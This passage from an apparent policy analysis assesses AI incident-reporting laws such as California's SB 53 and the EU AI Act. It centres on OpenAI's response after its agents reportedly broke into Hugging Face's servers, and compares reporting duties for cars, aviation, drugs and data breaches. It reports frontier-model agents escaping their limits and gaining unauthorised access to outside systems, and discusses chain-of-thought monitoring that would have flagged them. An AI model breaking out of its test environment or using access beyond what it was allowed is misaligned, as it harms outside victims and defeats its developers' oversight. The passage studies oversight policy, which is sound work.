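The September complaint is simpler. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including cyberattacks and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and pointed to its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it had used to assess the models. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

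This complaint looks fairly strong. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it doesn't seem to have followed its framework. If it assigned them but left them out of the system cards, it has to explain how the cards meet the legal requirement to summarise its risk assessments. OpenAI could argue that the test results it published cover the same risks, but that would be hard to argue for loss of control if the Midas Project is right about the older framework.

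Fortune's reports on the two complaints mention no penalty or lawsuit. In February, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. If the state proved all three violations alleged in September, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, and far less for OpenAI.

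SB 53 gave the Midas Project a legal basis for its complaints, and OpenAI had to defend the wording of its policy in public. But OpenAI released all the models anyway. The September complaint was possible only because OpenAI had made a specific promise, which gives other developers another reason to keep their own promises vague.

### Incident reports and regulators

The number of incident reports California has received isn't public, and the first official summary isn't due until 2027. At the August hearing on the Hugging Face attack, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that when the law passed, no frontier company's models had met its reporting thresholds, according to Mission Local.

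The evidence of a change is better in the EU. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute couldn't find a procedure for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI or Anthropic. By the end of July 2026, both had told the European Commission about their agents' attacks, and OpenAI had done so before it publicly announced its role. A private notice to a regulator brings a company no good publicity, so the AI Act is the most natural explanation. However, according to a spokesperson's statement cited by KQED, OpenAI also spoke to law enforcement and other government authorities, so it may have informed the Commission as part of a general effort. OpenAI didn't file reports about the German wiki or RubyGems.

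The Commission began enforcement only four months ago and has so far asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. In California, much of SB 53's effect will depend on money and staff. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the report that SB 53 draws on, told CalMatters that the law's practical impact is "heavily shaped" by how the state enforces it and how companies engage with it.

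According to *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 should also produce evidence about AI risks that later policies can use, a more modest aim than changing what developers do. So far, most public evidence about agents that escape their limits has come from sources other than SB 53.

### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI changed much more in the six weeks after the attack than it seems to have in the first six months of SB 53. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many research projects involving Astra or hacking until they could meet a stricter security standard.

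OpenAI now also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. Severe alerts page its staff, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

These changes in how OpenAI trains and tests models could prevent real harm. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It had improved those monitors with what it learned from this attack, though, so they might do worse against a different one. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The company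 had developed that protection before the attack but hadn't used it in the test.

Axios reports that Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins after OpenAI's announcement. In late July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED. By early September, Meta had disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. These companies had been subject to SB 53 since January, but the law doesn't require them to search old test records, and OpenAI's announcement gave the others an obvious reason to do so. Companies that disclosed nothing may have found nothing or may not have searched.

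### Why OpenAI acted

The reporting laws explain little of this. While SB 53 was in force, OpenAI had run hacking tests for months without chain-of-thought monitoring, and state officials said afterwards that it did not have to file a report with them. OpenAI cites the attack and Astra's capabilities as its reasons. A company's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but the timing is consistent with it.

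The law could have mattered less directly, because California can now fine OpenAI for ignoring the halt that its *Preparedness Framework* requires at the Critical level. Axios reports that OpenAI first paused some work after assessing how dangerous Astra's hacking ability might be. This is the best candidate for a case of the law delaying an AI model. But OpenAI adopted the rule before SB 53 existed, and a $1 million fine is tiny compared with the cost of delaying its main product, so it would probably have paused anyway. The law also allows OpenAI to rewrite the framework, which it is doing now that its models are reaching the thresholds.

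Publicity explains the disclosures better. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that by 24 July, AI executives were demanding details and OpenAI had promised to publish a technical report. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the next day, Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

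The German wiki episode is a useful comparison because it involved the same company, under the same laws, in the same summer. OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks but acknowledged it only after outside researchers published their findings. The wiki episode did much less harm, which may partly explain the delay, but OpenAI's quicker disclosure in the other case also came after the victim had gone public.

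OpenAI may also have expected new rules. The day after it announced its role, experts told Fortune (2026) that the attack could trigger regulation, and Connor Leahy of the campaign group Control AI said that people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the bill in 2025. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. A company that expects a duty to monitor its internal tests has a good reason to start early, which makes the effect of the existing laws even harder to isolate.

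There is little sign that customers forced the changes. OpenAI said the attack didn't affect customers' data or its products. OpenAI most likely made the changes because the attack alarmed its staff and publicity made it hard to do nothing. The alarm and publicity would have had less effect if the agents had broken into a company that didn't notice.

### Do disclosure laws only codify what developers already do?

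Senator Scott Wiener's office, which promoted SB 53, said the bill codifies "voluntary commitments". This seems largely right for the leading companies. Anthropic endorsed the bill and praised the flexibility it gives developers, which suggests the company didn't expect to have to change much.

But Wiener's office also said the bill would create a level playing field, so it should have the most effect on companies that had been doing less. Meta and xAI are the obvious American cases. Meta's grade rose, and it added more commitments to its framework than any other company in Zhu's sample. xAI's grade nearly halved, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure there that links a crossed threshold to a release decision. The law may have helped Meta improve, but it evidently isn't enough on its own to make a company improve.

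Others value the laws because they could keep companies from backsliding. The Stanford scores support this view, since they were falling before SB 53 took effect, when companies under commercial pressure had no legal reason to keep publishing. The record since then is mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, according to the 2026 index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement. Anthropic made its largest retreat in February, when SB 53 was already in force.

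SB 53 prohibits a large developer from withdrawing its framework, releasing a frontier model without a report, or lying about whether it kept its promises, but it still allows developers to promise less. This protection is worth having, although nobody can observe how many companies would have stopped publishing without it.

A stronger law might have changed more. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom argued that a law limited to the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", KQED reports. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors didn't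 cover its hacking tests, but only if the audit had included internal evaluations and taken place before July.

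## What similar duties did in other industries

The AI laws are too new for anyone to measure their long-term effects, but carmakers, airlines, drug companies and firms that hold personal data have worked under similar duties for years. Those duties had the most effect where someone besides the company could discover a failure and a regulator could take the product out of use. The measured effects are small or disputed where companies controlled nearly all the evidence, as with data breaches.

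### Crash reports for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest comparison because they are autonomous AI systems that act in public. In June 2021, the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered named companies to report crashes. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers systems that do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended.

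| What the crash involved | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an inflated airbag, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car crashed alone or hit something | 15th of the next month | No report |

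These triggers, such as an airbag inflating, need little judgement. The deadline starts when the company receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. It can correct its report later. A Californian AI developer, by contrast, first has to judge whether an event meets a much vaguer definition.

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the worst crashes and had to update the report on the tenth day. The 2025 amendment replaced this with the five-day deadline, added the $1,000 threshold, and mostly ended the requirement for several companies to report the same crash. It also ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the work fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208 for about 9,600 filings, or about two hours each.

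NHTSA refused requests to add near-misses to its reporting requirements because of the extra work. This is some evidence against collecting them for AI, but NHTSA already gets reports of thousands of crashes a year to learn from. An AI regulator that collected only reports of comparable harm would have almost none.

The data are useful for deciding which crashes to investigate, and NHTSA says the driver-assistance reports have informed numerous investigations. But they are bad for comparing companies because, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, companies don't have to report how far their cars drive. If one company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 20 in 2 million, the second has five times the crash rate, but the public data show only the number of crashes. A carmaker whose cars automatically transmit crash data will also report more crashes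 than one that relies on owners' complaints. An AI regulator could avoid the problem of missing mileage by asking each developer how many tasks its agents perform.

### How Cruise left out the worst part of a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect her underneath, tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

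According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging didn't play. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that day. It also filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. A second report on 11 October left it out too.

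California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met Cruise separately on 3 October. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that Cruise showed footage ending at the car's first stop and didn't disclose any later movement. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency, which Bloomberg News identifies as NHTSA, and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit with immediate effect, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

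Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Chapman 2024, *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty*). Cruise corrected its report to NHTSA on 3 November. The sources for the penalties below are the DMV's order, Claims Journal (2024), NHTSA's *Consent Order* and the U.S. Attorney's Office.

| Date | Authority | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
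| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension until Cruise corrected the deficiencies |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500, the maximum, at $7,500 for each of 15 days of withholding information |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of closer oversight |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000, with a criminal charge suspended for three years if Cruise cooperates |

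The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which probably mattered much less to Cruise than losing its permit. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition (GM, 2024). The crash and its aftermath had probably made the business less attractive, but the reporting duty did not close the service.

The written reports failed because Cruise chose what to include. The video showed what Cruise had left out, but the DMV knew to ask for the rest of the video only because another agency had told it what happened. An AI agent's activity log is the nearest equivalent to the video. California's AI incident form calls for a short statement but no log, so a developer could easily leave out facts in the same way.

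Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what went wrong. Fortune (2024) reports that the firm found employees had preferred to let the video "speak for itself", and that it criticised the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure. But Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. NHTSA had more than that report to rely on, because its settlement made Cruise file regular reports on miles driven, software updates and traffic violations. This gave the agency the mileage that its general order doesn't collect.

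### Data breach notification

In 2002, California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches, and every other state later copied it. Because the states acted in different years, economists can use a method called difference-in-differences to check whether companies or residents in a state changed more than those elsewhere after its law took effect.

Data breach disclosure laws most clearly benefited the people whose data had leaked. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used Federal Trade Commission data from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. This is plausible because people who know about a breach can watch their accounts.

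Companies improved their security only slightly after California required them to disclose data breaches. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) tracked the web server software of 213,810 companies, since old software is easier to hack. The law led companies based in California to use software that was 1.8–2.8% newer. By one estimate, that is about ten days newer on average, and about a month newer for the most popular websites. The true effect could be larger, because the comparison group included companies based elsewhere that had Californian customers and so also had to comply.

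It is less clear whether the laws reduced breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, and suggests that this may be due to inconsistent standards and poor public information. Other researchers using the same general method have found a significant reduction. Notification laws also reveal breaches that companies would previously have kept quiet, which makes before-and-after counts hard to interpret.

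Data breach disclosure laws were supposed to work by making companies afraid of losing customers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) studied 302 stores of a retailer that had disclosed a large breach and found no decline in revenue. This is evidence from only one retailer, but if shoppers stay after their own data leaks, an AI developer's customers may also stay after its agent attacks someone else.

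A more specific incentive seems to have worked better. Murciano-Goroff cites a finding by Miller and Tucker that companies encrypted more data in states whose laws exempted the loss of encrypted data. The draft trigger proposed earlier likewise exempts attempts that a safeguard blocked, so developers with better safeguards would file fewer reports.

### Near-miss reports in aviation

In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made a similar mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

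The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports and removed the names since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

The system gets roughly 100,000 reports a year, but its effect on safety is hard to measure. Fatal crashes became much rarer over the same decades, but airlines also improved training and installed collision warnings. There is better evidence on how complete aviation reporting can be. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's databases. A bird strike often leaves a mark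 on the aircraft, and more than one person may know about it. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

Reports are of little use if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The FAA had left the helicopter route open despite having data on earlier close calls. In that data, investigators found 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner there had passed within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

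### Reports of harm from medicines

American drug companies must report serious side effects they learn about, but doctors and patients mostly choose whether to report. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Dixon and Frase write in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that voluntary reporting in healthcare also missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

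A few reports can still be enough if the harm is rare and distinctive. In 1999, 15 reports of a type of bowel obstruction in infants led US officials to suspend the use of a new rotavirus vaccine, less than a year after they had licensed it. The harm from the painkiller Vioxx was much harder to detect. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway, so a doctor had little reason to blame it. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because a randomised trial had revealed the danger.

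AI agents can probably fail in both ways. An agent taking over a stranger's server is so unusual that one report would be enough to start an investigation. But if an agent makes a customer's code slightly less secure, the customer will probably blame an ordinary bug. Incident reports won't reveal that pattern, so someone would have to compare the agent's work with a control, as the Vioxx trial did.

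### Approval before sale

The best-known success of approval before sale involved thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Europe when an American company applied to market it in 1960. The company could start selling it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate and asked for more. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but the FDA knew of only 17 in the United States.

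Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, only had to find that the company hadn't shown the drug was safe, not prove that it was dangerous. During the resulting delay, evidence of harm arrived from other countries. Some cases of birth defects still occurred in the United States because the company had already given out tablets for supposed trials. AI rules that apply only at release leave a similar gap, because developers can deploy a system internally before then.

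The Boeing 737 MAX also went through government approval, but the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the plane's nose down if that sensor indicated it was pointing too high. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the FAA staff who set pilot training requirements didn't learn of this. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of the responding employees who did the delegated checking reported undue pressure.

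In October 2018, a bad sensor reading triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let the planes keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing another 157 people. Two years later, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

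Delegation doesn't always fail, since the FAA has used it for decades and airliners are very safe. In this case, the checkers worked for the company seeking approval, and the FAA didn't know enough to notice what was missing. AI developers also do most of their own testing, usually with no regulator whose approval they need. After the first crash, the FAA had the information it had lacked but still waited, so better reporting alone wouldn't have prevented the second.

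### What AI regulators have

Four conditions explain much of the difference between these cases: someone outside the company can discover a failure, staying silent has worse consequences than reporting, people who report honestly get some protection, and the regulator can act on what it learns. The table compares NHTSA with the AI regulators on three of these conditions.

| Regulator | How it could learn of an unreported incident | Maximum fine | Power to withdraw a dangerous product |
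| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA, for cars | Police reports, news stories, owners' complaints and its own investigations | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series | Yes, through recalls |
| California, for AI | Tips from the public, which it doesn't have to review | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | No |
| New York, for AI, from 2027 | It can require further reports by regulation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, for large developers only | No |
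| European Commission, for AI | It can demand information and evaluate models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes |

The European Commission comes closest to meeting the conditions, although few of its staff work on enforcement. California is the weakest. Its fine is also a fixed sum, whereas NHTSA's grows each day a company fails to report and would pass $1 million after 36 days.

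None of the AI regulators offers protection as strong as pilots get. Wei and Heim explain that such protection is hard to add to an ordinary reporting duty because a system for helping an industry learn needs people to report their own mistakes, while a system for holding companies to account may punish them for it. They find that systems rarely do both, and suggest running separate ones. AI developers could be required to report serious incidents to a regulator that can fine them, while individual engineers could report near-misses to a body that cannot issue fines and keeps their names secret.

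### Where the comparison breaks down

NHTSA's order names 106 companies, while only a handful of developers build frontier models. NASA's method of removing names from reports would therefore do little to hide which company a report came from, so it would protect individual engineers better than their employers. But with so few frontier developers, a regulator with 20 good inspectors could get to know each of them well.

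AI models also change much faster than planes or medicines. US officials took about ten months to spot the problem with the rotavirus vaccine, which was quick for a medicine. By the time a regulator sees a pattern in one AI model's failures, most customers may be using its successor. But many of the mistakes behind the Hugging Face attack, such as running tests without proper monitoring, could happen again with any model. AI incident reports should therefore cover the developer's working practices in as much detail as the model's behaviour.

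The biggest difference with AI incidents is that outsiders may be unable to detect them. A car crash leaves a wreck and often a police report, while an agent that copies a password may leave a trace only in its developer's logs. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers, but nobody outside OpenAI could have seen the message board that preceded it. AI incidents are most like data breaches in this respect, and breach notification has the least encouraging record of the duties described here. Requiring developers to report their own incidents will probably have a similarly modest effect unless someone else can look at the logs. Embedded evaluators could do this if the law let them report their findings to the regulator without the developer's permission.
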